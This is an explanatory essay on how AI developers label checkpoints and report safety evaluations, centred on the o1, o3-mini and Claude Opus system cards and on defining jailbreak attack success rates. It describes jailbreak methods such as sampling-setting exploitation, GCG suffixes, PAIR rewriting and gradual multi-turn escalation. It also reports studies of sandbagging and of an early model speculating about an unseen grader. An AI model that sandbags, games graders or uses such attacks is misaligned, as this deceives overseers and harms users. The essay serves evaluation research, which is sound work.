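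The document that contains the results needs a version too. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 system card after publishing it. One correction lowered the model's single-agent score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 83.97% to 83.73%, because Anthropic had found three more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. The change is tiny, but someone who cites "the Opus 4.6 system card" could mean either figure.

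### What went wrong with the o1 card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 with a system card whose original version, dated 5 December, did not list the checkpoints or match them to the tests. In it, OpenAI (2024) warned that the figures for the model in use might "vary slightly" from those in the card. The section on preparedness evaluations, which test for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, described the model tested as "near-final".

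Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse on some tests than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September. For example, o1 solved 13% of the college-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, and guessed that it had compressed the weights too far or cut the model's thinking time. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, replied that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He added that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better.

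In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected this exchange and objected to the testing as well as the communication. Preparedness evaluations exist to establish whether a model is too dangerous to release, and OpenAI had run them on a model that its own employee described as weaker than the one it released. Roon replied that the evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But a low score from a weaker checkpoint is poor evidence that the released model is not dangerous. Mowshowitz also complained that he could find no results for o1 pro, a more powerful version. He wrote to OpenAI on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later.

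On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a section on the scope of testing to the card. The section named two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release", and stated which tests had used each. OpenAI had run the refusal, jailbreak and other safety evaluations on the release checkpoint, as well as the multilingual and visible reasoning evaluations. External red teaming and the preparedness evaluations had used the near-final checkpoint. The card was already out of date by then in another way, because it did not cover the improved o1 that OpenAI had launched on 17 December. The top of the web page still gives 5 December as the date of the update, and only a footnote gives the date the section was added.

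The new section showed that even a careful reader, Mowshowitz, had assigned results to the wrong model. He had concluded that the refusal tests did not use the released o1, but they did. He had also assumed that METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, had tested the final model, although the card mentioned "an earlier checkpoint". A two-column list on 5 December would have prevented the first mistake and probably the second.

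Even the revised list is incomplete. Red teamers had access to "various snapshots" from October to early December, so "near-final checkpoint" can't describe everything they tested. METR's checkpoint has no label. In the transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, the model is called "o1-redteam", a third name that is missing from the list.

OpenAI "determined" that the earlier results still applied to the release because the two checkpoints shared a base model and the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. But better instruction following could have raised the hacking scores, since OpenAI itself had attributed o1's lower scores largely to o1-preview's being better at following instructions. The overall risk rating may well have stayed the same, as OpenAI had also rated o1-preview a low cybersecurity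 risk despite its higher scores. However, the card includes no measurement that would show whether it did.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC in May 2025 that the late changes could not have caused a significant jump in the model's intelligence or reasoning and so required no new evaluations, NBC Los Angeles reported. He conceded that OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly. His argument is plausible for tests limited by reasoning ability but less convincing for red teaming, which depends on what a model tends to do. A short stage of post-training can change that a good deal without making the model more intelligent.

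### Better labels and a moving baseline

OpenAI had changed its practice by the time it released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) listed the checkpoints near the start of the o3-mini system card and used the name "o3-mini" for the launched one unless otherwise noted. OpenAI also ran most of the preparedness evaluations on the launched checkpoint.

| | o1 | o3-mini |
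|---|---|---|
| Refusal and jailbreak tests | 5 December release | launched checkpoint |
| External red teaming | near-final checkpoint and other snapshots | near-final checkpoint |
| Persuasion tests with human participants | near-final checkpoint | near-final checkpoint |
| Other preparedness evaluations | near-final checkpoint | launched checkpoint |

A few results are still easy to attribute to the wrong checkpoint. OpenAI gave the near-final checkpoint to a public jailbreaking contest and reported a 3.6% attack success rate "for o3-mini". The paragraph before that sentence identifies the checkpoint, but anyone who copies the sentence alone will attribute the figure to the launched model. Putting the full identifier in every table heading and next to every headline figure would prevent this.

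The larger difficulty with the o3-mini card is that it compares o3-mini with the "latest versions" of models already in use, such as GPT-4o. In one test, the model acts as a math tutor with system prompt instructions not to give away the answer, and a user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time in the o1 card and 62% in the o3-mini card, less than two months later. OpenAI explained that it had meanwhile trained GPT-4o to prioritize higher-level instructions.

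This makes GPT-4o a moving baseline. On the tutor test, o1 beat GPT-4o by 62 percentage points in December, and o3-mini beat it by 26 in January. o3-mini scored lower than o1, 88% against 95%, but the lead shrank mostly because GPT-4o improved. Someone comparing only the two leads would greatly overestimate the gap between o1 and o3-mini.

The same tables may mix results from different dates. GPT-4o's score changed between the two cards in eight of the nine results on conflicting instructions, while o1's stayed the same in all nine, even though OpenAI had updated o1 in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI retested GPT-4o and copied the o1 figures from the earlier card. That would be a reasonable way to save effort, but the table should give the version and test date for each column.

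Changing the test can change a baseline score as much as changing the model can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a near-zero success rate for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena with visible reasoning, while the earlier card reported 18%. The difference probably comes from a new test setup, which Anthropic had introduced with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. For another test of stealth, based on tasks in high-stakes software environments, Anthropic rightly remeasured all the models in the comparison after improving its testing infrastructure. A developer who publishes a series of results should keep at least one old checkpoint frozen and retest it whenever the test changes, so that readers can tell how much of a difference comes from the new test.

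### Arguing that an earlier result still holds

Repeating every test on every checkpoint would be wasteful, so developers will keep applying older results to newer models. To do so convincingly, they need to explain what changed in training, which tests they repeated, and how small a difference those tests could have detected.

The developer should describe the training specifically enough for a reader to guess what might go wrong. "Incremental improvements" could mean a few hundred examples of correctly formatted tables or a week of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The developer should give the method, the kind and amount of data, and whether any of it concerned refusals, tool use or the subject of the older test. In its two cards, OpenAI reported that the base model stayed the same and that the later training was minor, but not how much training there was.

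The next thing needed is a test that was run on both checkpoints. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini cards don't identify one, and each divides its evaluations between two checkpoints. OpenAI wrote in both cards that it ran evaluations throughout training, so it may have had suitable results and left them out.

An unchanged score on a repeated test is only as reassuring as the test is precise. Suppose a developer runs 400 harmful goals on each checkpoint and gets an attack success rate of 5% both times. If the two runs count as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

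1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with a true rise from 5% to almost 8%. With 4,000 goals on each checkpoint, the margin would shrink to about one point. A developer should publish this margin and decide beforehand how large a change would be tolerable. If a rise of two points would call for a new round of red teaming, the 400-goal test can't justify skipping it.

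The repeated test must also be sensitive to the behaviour in question. A stable refusal rate on single prompts is some evidence that a red-teaming result about similar requests still holds, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the model can now plan a cyberattack, or whether it complies with a harmful request after twenty turns of conversation. For o1, rerunning the hacking challenges would have been a good choice, since OpenAI already suspected that instruction following had affected them.

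A developer can sometimes draw conclusions from how a behaviour develops. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card describes a test for hidden information in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on paraphrases of it. If the wording or punctuation had carried useful hidden information, paraphrasing would have erased most of it, and the second copy should have done worse on mathematics problems. The two copies did about equally well.

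The test was expensive, so Anthropic used reasoning from a checkpoint taken before the end of training. It expected a similar result from the released model because encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning had already happened. This argument is better than OpenAI's because a reader can see that it would fail if encoded reasoning appeared suddenly in the last part of training. It is still a prediction that no repeated test has confirmed.

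Behaviour can also disappear between checkpoints. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, early in its training, speculated about what an unseen grader might check in tasks that did not mention grading. It saw no clear cases of the final model openly reasoning this way. Anthropic published excerpts from the early transcripts and explained when in training they occurred. Without that explanation, a reader would take them for the final model's behaviour.

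### Anthropic's snapshots

Anthropic calls intermediate checkpoints "snapshots". For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tested several snapshots that had received broad safety training, several "helpful-only" versions without that training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did best on biological and chemical weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic counted the scores of all of them in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, and many of the published results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

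Using the highest score from any snapshot is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to release a model. If one snapshot can solve a dangerous problem, the final model may be able to solve it with better prompting or a little extra training. But the highest scores on different tests may not all belong to the same snapshot, and they don't show whether ability was rising or falling when training ended. A developer can provide this information by publishing every snapshot's scores and marking the highest as the ones used for the decision.

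Anthropic also used the snapshots to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to avoid triggering stricter safeguards. It drew 1,000 random transcripts of such tests from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or half-hearted help. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for generally concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

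A model that sandbags might not write down its intention, so Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later snapshots did worse than earlier ones. It flagged a task if the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores was above the 70th percentile of a later one's. Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition.

Anthropic could explain six of the eight. Two tests of AI research were nearly at their maximum score and prone to cheating by the model. In three tests on biological, chemical or similar weapons, the later snapshots had refused more often, while the helpful-only version didn't refuse and scored highly. One cybersecurity result came from a quirk that vanished when the model had more context. The other two were also weapons tests. A brief investigation suggested harmless variation, but Anthropic acknowledged that it did not clearly understand the drop.

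This is among the best uses of intermediate checkpoints in any system card, because testing only the final model could not have revealed a decline. But a model that sandbagged from the first tested checkpoint would show no decline, and one that hid only part of a growing ability might show a rise. Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging could escape its checks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubted that developers can rely on models to reveal an intention to sandbag in their visible reasoning. He suggested comparing dangerous abilities with closely related harmless ones, since a model that does very well at ordinary biology but fails at its dangerous counterpart would be suspicious.

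He also drew attention to the outside testing, in which the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. A result from such a test describes that snapshot, so the developer should explain to readers why it would also apply to the release, just as it should for any internal result.

The Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 continues the transcript review but without transcripts from partly trained snapshots, and its sandbagging section no longer compares scores over the course of training. Anthropic examined 780 transcripts: 500 from a helpful-only version, 240 from AI research tests on the final model, and 40 from a biological design test. The threshold for human review also rose, from any sandbagging score above 0 to a score above 1 out of 10. Reviewers examined five transcripts and found no clear sandbagging, but because of these changes the result isn't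 directly comparable with the one for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic still tests intermediate versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the company generally evaluates several snapshots and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. By default, though, the card reports results for the final snapshot with safeguards, so readers learn that a trend influenced the decision but don't get the series of scores they would need to judge that trend.

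### Results with and without safeguards

Unlike the other snapshots, the helpful-only versions are used by developers to find out what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, whether through a jailbreak, further training or stolen weights. These results are called pre-mitigation, and those for a model with its safeguards in place are called post-mitigation. Post-mitigation results show how well the safeguards work against the attacks in the test, but they reveal little about the damage that would follow if the safeguards failed.

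*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the difference with four released models. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they used the chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark as a substitute, because these are worded mildly enough that the models would answer. They then turned the questions into realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge: both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly, so jailbreaking it would probably give an attacker less.

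Their survey of developers is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI reported both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not publish post-mitigation results on the same dangers. Google tested Gemini 1.5 after mitigation but did not publish pre-mitigation results on the same dangers. Meta gave only a general statement for Llama 3.1, Alibaba published basic post-mitigation tests for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

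Anthropic, at least, now reports results with and without safeguards for some risks. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the model is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about equal to it with safeguards. A reader who saw only the results with safeguards would miss the increase in underlying ability. For Opus 5, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an online influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained model refused to try. The model's limited ability would still protect people if the refusals failed.

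A pre-mitigation model is usually a separate branch rather than an earlier point on the path to release. OpenAI described the pre-mitigation version of o1 as a research model without the additional safety training. For o3-mini, it said it had actively trained the pre-mitigation version not to refuse. A base model straight from pretraining has no safety training either, but it follows instructions poorly, so its scores would understate what an attacker could get from a finished assistant. Developers should therefore give the pre-mitigation model its own identifier, name the checkpoint from which it branched, and describe how they removed or avoided refusals.

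Published risk ratings can't replace the scores from before and after mitigation. OpenAI's safety advisers gave o1 and o3-mini the same ratings after mitigation as before, to err on the side of caution. That was prudent, but readers can't tell from the ratings whether the safeguards worked.

Building a helpful-only branch for every checkpoint would cost too much for most developers. A reasonable compromise is to build one at the end of each major training stage and one from the release candidate, then run the same dangerous-capability tests on each branch and the ordinary checkpoint it came from. When a model learns to refuse, the ordinary checkpoints' scores can fall while the helpful-only scores keep rising. The developer will then know that the dangerous ability is still growing even though the model refuses more often.

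## Defining the attack success rate so that two figures measure the same thing

A developer can label every checkpoint correctly and still publish attack success rates that can't be compared. If testers make one attempt at each goal on one checkpoint and fifty on the next, the second rate will usually be higher even when the two checkpoints behave identically. Chouldechova and colleagues explain when two rates can be compared, and much of their explanation covers what testers should define before testing.

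### The quantity behind the figure

They start with an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of the patients in a trial survive three years on a new drug, and 40% do on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know the survival rate among everyone who might take the new drug. That rate is the estimand, and the 65% is an estimate of it. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, however large the trial, because the estimands differ.

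An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, which has no definite value until the tester specifies three things. The success criteria define which responses count as unwanted behaviour. The goal distribution defines which harmful requests the figure covers and how common each kind is. The attack conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, and how the model is set up. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at each goal into one verdict.

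For a fraud test, the attack success rate might be defined as the probability that a checkpoint answers a fraud request, drawn at random from the company's logs, with usable instructions when the attacker sends it once, unaltered, with no system prompt and at a temperature of 0.7. A tester who changes any part of this definition is measuring a different quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, would show something about relative safety. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR actually measures its estimand. This requires suitable test goals and an accurate judge. A precise definition isn't enough, because a tester could define unwanted behaviour as any response containing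 the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, yet learn nothing about safety.

Repeating the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, since the model may have trained on the prompts in the meantime. Different tests can measure the same thing. For example, to measure toxic speech across Canada, a tester needs one definition of toxicity but separate prompts in English and French.

### One response against 392

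Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who developed an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the sampling settings until the model complies. Huang and colleagues compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string to add to the request that makes the model comply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, and they concluded that their attack was more effective.

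But the two attacks had very different numbers of chances to produce a harmful response. For each goal, Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. GCG took 500 steps to improve its added string, then produced only one response with the final string for the judge to evaluate. A goal that yields a harmful response 1% of the time would almost certainly yield at least one in 392 tries.

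Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by trying 392 of the strings from GCG's search and counting a goal as reached if any of them works. Without such a test, the published figures can't show which attack is better.

They also tested how much the sampling settings mattered. Using 100 harmful prompts and two sizes of Llama 2, they took 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. High temperatures helped mostly by making the responses more varied, which is useful only to an attacker who tries repeatedly.

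Repeating a plain prompt can succeed about as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing roughly 50 attempts per goal. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, most of the others scored below 0.6, and the baseline, with one response per prompt, scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 base prompts to that model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached 0.83. The judges were not identical, so the gap of 0.05 means little.

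These models are old, and many of the 160 prompts weren't really harmful, so the rates are weak evidence of how dangerous current systems are. But the effect of repetition applies to any model whose responses vary.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Suppose a goal succeeds with probability p each time the attacker tries it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

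1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this comes to about 98%. The best-of-k ASR for a whole test is the average of this quantity over all goals, each with its own p. It therefore depends on how p varies across goals, which the one-shot ASR doesn't show.

The table compares three invented checkpoints. At checkpoint A, 5% of goals always succeed and the rest never do. At checkpoint B, every goal succeeds with probability 0.05, and at checkpoint C, with probability 0.02.

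| | One-shot ASR | Best-of-10 ASR | Best-of-50 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Checkpoint B | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Checkpoint C | 2% | 18% | 64% |

A and B look identical in a one-shot test, but an attacker with 50 attempts per goal would achieve nearly every goal against B and no new ones against A. If attempts are independent, any checkpoint with a one-shot ASR of 5% must have a best-of-50 ASR between A's 5% and B's 92%. Checkpoint C looks safer than A after one or two attempts and less safe from the third onwards, so a developer who publishes only one of these columns is in effect choosing which checkpoint looks better.

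The same arithmetic explains the temperature experiment. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average success rate barely changed, but many of the prompts with a small chance succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

Developers can avoid choosing a single k by recording the result of every attempt. If c of n attempts on a goal succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n include at least one success is

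1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a goal with two successes in 50 attempts, the best-of-10 estimate is about 36%. Averaging such estimates over all goals gives the ASR for any budget up to n. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often leave the calculation of an ASR unclear, and that later researchers usually can't correct the figures without detailed logs.

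Running a prompt several times doesn't have to change what the attack success rate (ASR) measures. Anthropic's guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, recommends making several attempts and averaging the scores. The average of 50 attempts still estimates the one-shot ASR, only more precisely. Taking the best of the 50 instead measures how often at least one attempt succeeds. A note that the tester "ran each prompt 50 times" is therefore incomplete unless it also says which method was used.

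The common label "Top-1" is ambiguous. Some researchers use it when they count a goal as a success if any of several attacks works on it. Others use it for the single attack with the highest attack success rate across all goals. Suppose one jailbreak template works on 40 of 100 goals and a second works on 40 different ones. Counting the goals on which either template works gives 80%, while taking the best single template gives 40%.

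### goodness@0.1

OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub aggregates the results of its StrongREJECT jailbreak test differently, using a metric called goodness@0.1. The o1 system card defines it as the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. The tester tries every technique on a prompt, then averages the model's safety over the 10% that worked best. Unlike with ASR, a higher score means a safer model.

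This makes goodness@0.1 stricter than an average over all techniques, because it excludes the attacks that the model resists most easily. The most effective techniques can also differ from prompt to prompt, as they would for an attacker who adapts the method to the goal.

With ten techniques and one response to each, the top 10% is a single technique. If each response scores either 0 or 1, goodness@0.1 then equals 1 minus the best-of-10 ASR. With more techniques, the measure becomes more lenient than best-of-k. Suppose one of ten techniques works on every prompt and the other nine never do, which gives a score of 0. If the tester adds ten useless techniques, the top 10% contains one technique that works and one that doesn't, so the score rises to 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed and an attacker would still succeed every time. Two goodness@0.1 scores are therefore comparable only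 if they come from the same list of techniques, and converting one to an ASR requires the results for each technique.

### Which goals, and what counts as reaching them

Some of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts are plainly harmless requests, and some others only ask whether the model can do something forbidden, such as generate campaign materials for particular groups. If the model answers "yes, what do you need?", the attack may count as a success even though the model hasn't produced anything.

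Difficulty also varies between categories, so a developer's separate ASRs for each category may not be comparable. A checkpoint with an ASR of 40% on adult content and 10% on hate speech may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content attacks may just be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If the prompts come from real use in proportion to how often people send them, the two rates at least describe what happens in practice. For a series of checkpoints, the tester should keep the goals fixed, or report results on the unchanged goals separately when adding new ones.

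Two tests can share their goals but define success differently. For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) and *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) both use HarmBench prompts. The first instructs its judge to record a success if the model helps or "does not clearly refuse". The second requires harmful or actionable help and excludes a response that "stays too vague". Even if both judges followed their instructions perfectly, a rambling answer with no useful content would count as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second.

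Responses that are neither explicit refusals nor successful attacks can be common. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with research agents built on them. When GPT-6-Luna received harmful requests directly, its average ASR was 2.7%, but it explicitly refused only 46.0% of the time, so about half of its responses were neither. DrugAgent, an agent built on the same model, explicitly refused just 8.7% of requests and had an even lower ASR of 1.3%. Calculating DrugAgent's ASR as 100% minus its refusal rate would have given 91.3%.

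Refusing can itself be harmful on some topics. In a research post on safety evaluations published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued that such a model could score well on refusals while failing someone who needs empathy and directions to human help. A developer who tests this topic needs criteria for good responses as well as harmful ones.

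### Attacks fixed in advance and attacks built for each checkpoint

For the same training run, static attacks can give very different results from adaptive attacks such as GCG, which change in response to the model.

Suppose a developer uses GCG to build attack strings against the checkpoint at step 1,000 and measures an ASR of 30%. At step 2,000, the same strings succeed 12% of the time, but new strings built for that checkpoint succeed 28% of the time. An attacker could build new strings and do almost as well as before, so the fall from 30% to 12% doesn't show that the later checkpoint is much harder to attack.

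That static comparison is also lopsided, since both checkpoints face attacks tailored to the first. A developer can fix this by building the static attacks against an outside model and using them on every checkpoint. The ASR then measures resistance to jailbreaks that people copy from elsewhere, which is a realistic threat.

For adaptive attacks, the tester has to keep the procedure constant and let the prompts vary. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which tests how AI systems affect their users, does this. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user in every conversation, with the same templates and settings for each model under test, but its messages depend on that model's replies. If the developers had switched to a more skilful simulated user halfway through, the later models would have faced a harder test.

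The ASR also depends on whether an attack is tested on the same goals used to build it. A tester who picks the best of 50 templates needs to measure it again on fresh goals, just as a team does after picking the best of ten checkpoints. This second ASR shows how often the template works for an attacker who brings it ready-made to a new request. The ASR on the original goals applies to an attacker who can practise on the exact request.

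A tester should also report the budget of an adaptive attack, including the number of attempts, how many rounds of rewriting are allowed, which model does the rewriting, and whether the attacker sees the judge's verdict after each attempt. Seeing the verdict gives the test attacker an advantage over a real one, who may not be able to tell working instructions from plausible nonsense. Generation Exploitation avoided giving this advantage by having a separate model choose the response to submit. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge itself choose, the ASR rose only modestly, but the difference could be larger for technical goals.

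Static and adaptive results measure different things, so it makes sense to publish both. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* gives separate figures for direct requests and for PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Under PAIR, GPT-5.2 on its own had an ASR of 56%, and CACTUS, an agent built on the same model, had 36%. These figures are rough because each test had only 50 requests.

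### One message or a whole conversation

Many tests send one message and judge one reply. In its November post, Anthropic argued that such tests miss people who escalate gradually. "A model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth," it wrote, as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. According to Business Standard, one of Anthropic's examples is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people.

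Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Neither news report gives attack success rates for single messages and conversations, so the example shows how a single-message test could miss a problem, but not how often.

Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single messages and conversations in *Proprietary Problems*, a study from Cisco, which sells security products. The table shows five of the models, with figures from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

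| | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages and clearly worse in multi-turn conversations. A buyer who saw only the single-message results could choose the wrong model for a chatbot that holds long conversations. Settings also mattered, since turning on reasoning cut Grok's multi-turn ASR to 43.5%.

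Given the Nova Micro result, the two tests must have differed in their attacks or goals as well as in length. If each conversation had opened with one of the single-turn prompts, and a success at any turn had counted, the multi-turn ASR could hardly have been so much lower. The study used 30,090 single prompts but only 1,456 conversations, or about 2,000 prompts and 97 conversations per model. Cisco suggests that developers manually review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which was true of eight of the 15 models. A large gap is worth investigating, but it could come from the choice of prompts as easily as from the model.

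Keeping the wording the same is a better way to isolate the effect of conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave three assistants the same user messages separately, combined in one prompt, and as a five-turn conversation. A developer could do this for every checkpoint. It wouldn't measure attacks that adapt to the replies, but a difference between the results would have far fewer possible explanations.

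The number of turns also needs to stay fixed. If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the others, it will fail in about 10% of ten-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. This is the best-of-k formula with turns in place of attempts. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates separate sets of 1,300 conversations with one, three, five and seven turns, and reports a rate for each. It calls these rates "ASR@K", where K is the number of turns, but readers used to best-of-k results could take "ASR@5" to mean five attempts.

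Even a whole conversation may be too short a test for agents that keep memories between conversations. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that attack success measures only the immediate outcome. An agent might ignore a malicious instruction today, store it, and act on it next week. Testers of such agents should state how long they watched for effects after the attack.

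### Errors, blocked requests and the denominator

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful requests to a model. Twenty succeed and 300 get a response that doesn't meet the success criteria. A filter blocks 40 before they reach the model, and another 40 end in network errors. The attack success rate is 5.0% if all 400 requests count, 5.6% without the errors, and 6.3% without the errors or the blocked requests.

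How to count blocked requests depends on what the figure describes. For the release version, the filter is part of the system, so a blocked request is a failed attack and belongs in the denominator. For the checkpoint alone, a blocked request provides no evidence, because the weights never processed it. The tester should rerun these requests with the filter off. Leaving them out would skew the list of goals, since filters tend to catch the most blatant requests. Without the rerun, a developer who adds a filter halfway through training could report a fall in ASR that has nothing to do with the checkpoints.

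The way testers access a model can also change the result. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, because it had tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, whereas ChatGPT can include extra instructions and safety filters. OpenAI had also relaxed some of the external filters for the exercise.

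Errors are simpler to handle because the tester can usually repeat the request. If some requests keep returning errors, the tester can publish their number and the range of possible results. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 40 requests that returned errors might otherwise have succeeded, so the release version's ASR on these goals lies between 5% and 15%. In a best-of-k test, errors also use up attempts, so an attack with ten planned attempts at a goal and four timeouts has only six chances to succeed.

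The attacking model can fail too. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a persuasion test in which Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play someone willing to change their mind. It refused on all 672 turns and returned no text. A model asked to write jailbreaks for a safety test could easily refuse in the same way. If the tester counted each refusal as a failed attack, the target would get an ASR of zero without facing any attacks. A results table should therefore report how many attacks reached the target.

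Sometimes the model receives every prompt but has little opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic scores Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour even in sessions where such behaviour is unlikely to arise, and notes that the scores are therefore most useful for comparing models. If one session in ten gives a model an opportunity to mislead and it does so in half of those, its overall rate is 5%. If two sessions in ten gave that opportunity in a later test, the same model's rate would be 10%.

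## Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the responses the judge marks as successes, and judges make mistakes, so the ASRs from two tests may not be comparable even when the tests use the same goals, attempts and denominator. If attacks rarely succeed, most of the responses a judge marks as successes can be false alarms.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

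Let a be the true ASR, the share of responses that really meet the success criteria. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those responses that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other responses that it marks by mistake. For a test with one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues add the two groups together:

expected measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

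Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses (its TPR) and 3% of harmless ones (its FPR), and training halves the true ASR from 2% to 1%. The measured ASR falls only from about 4.7% to 3.9%, a drop of less than a fifth, because most of the flagged responses are false alarms. In a test of 4,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint, the judge would flag about 190, 72 of them correctly and 118 wrongly.

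When the true ASR is high, the judge underestimates it because there are more successes to miss. With the same judge, a true ASR of 60% would appear as about 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point where the two kinds of error cancel, which for this judge is a true ASR of 23%.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how far off the measured ASR will be. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected measured ASR is 46%. On the second, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected measured ASR is 60% and the system appears much worse than the first, even though they are equally safe.

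Accuracy is even less informative when most responses are refusals. At a true ASR of 2%, a judge that never marked anything as a success would be 98% accurate and would report an ASR of zero. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that a small language model used as a judge, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could agree with a much stronger judge on nearly four-fifths of responses and still under-report jailbreak success by a factor of more than twenty.

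### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

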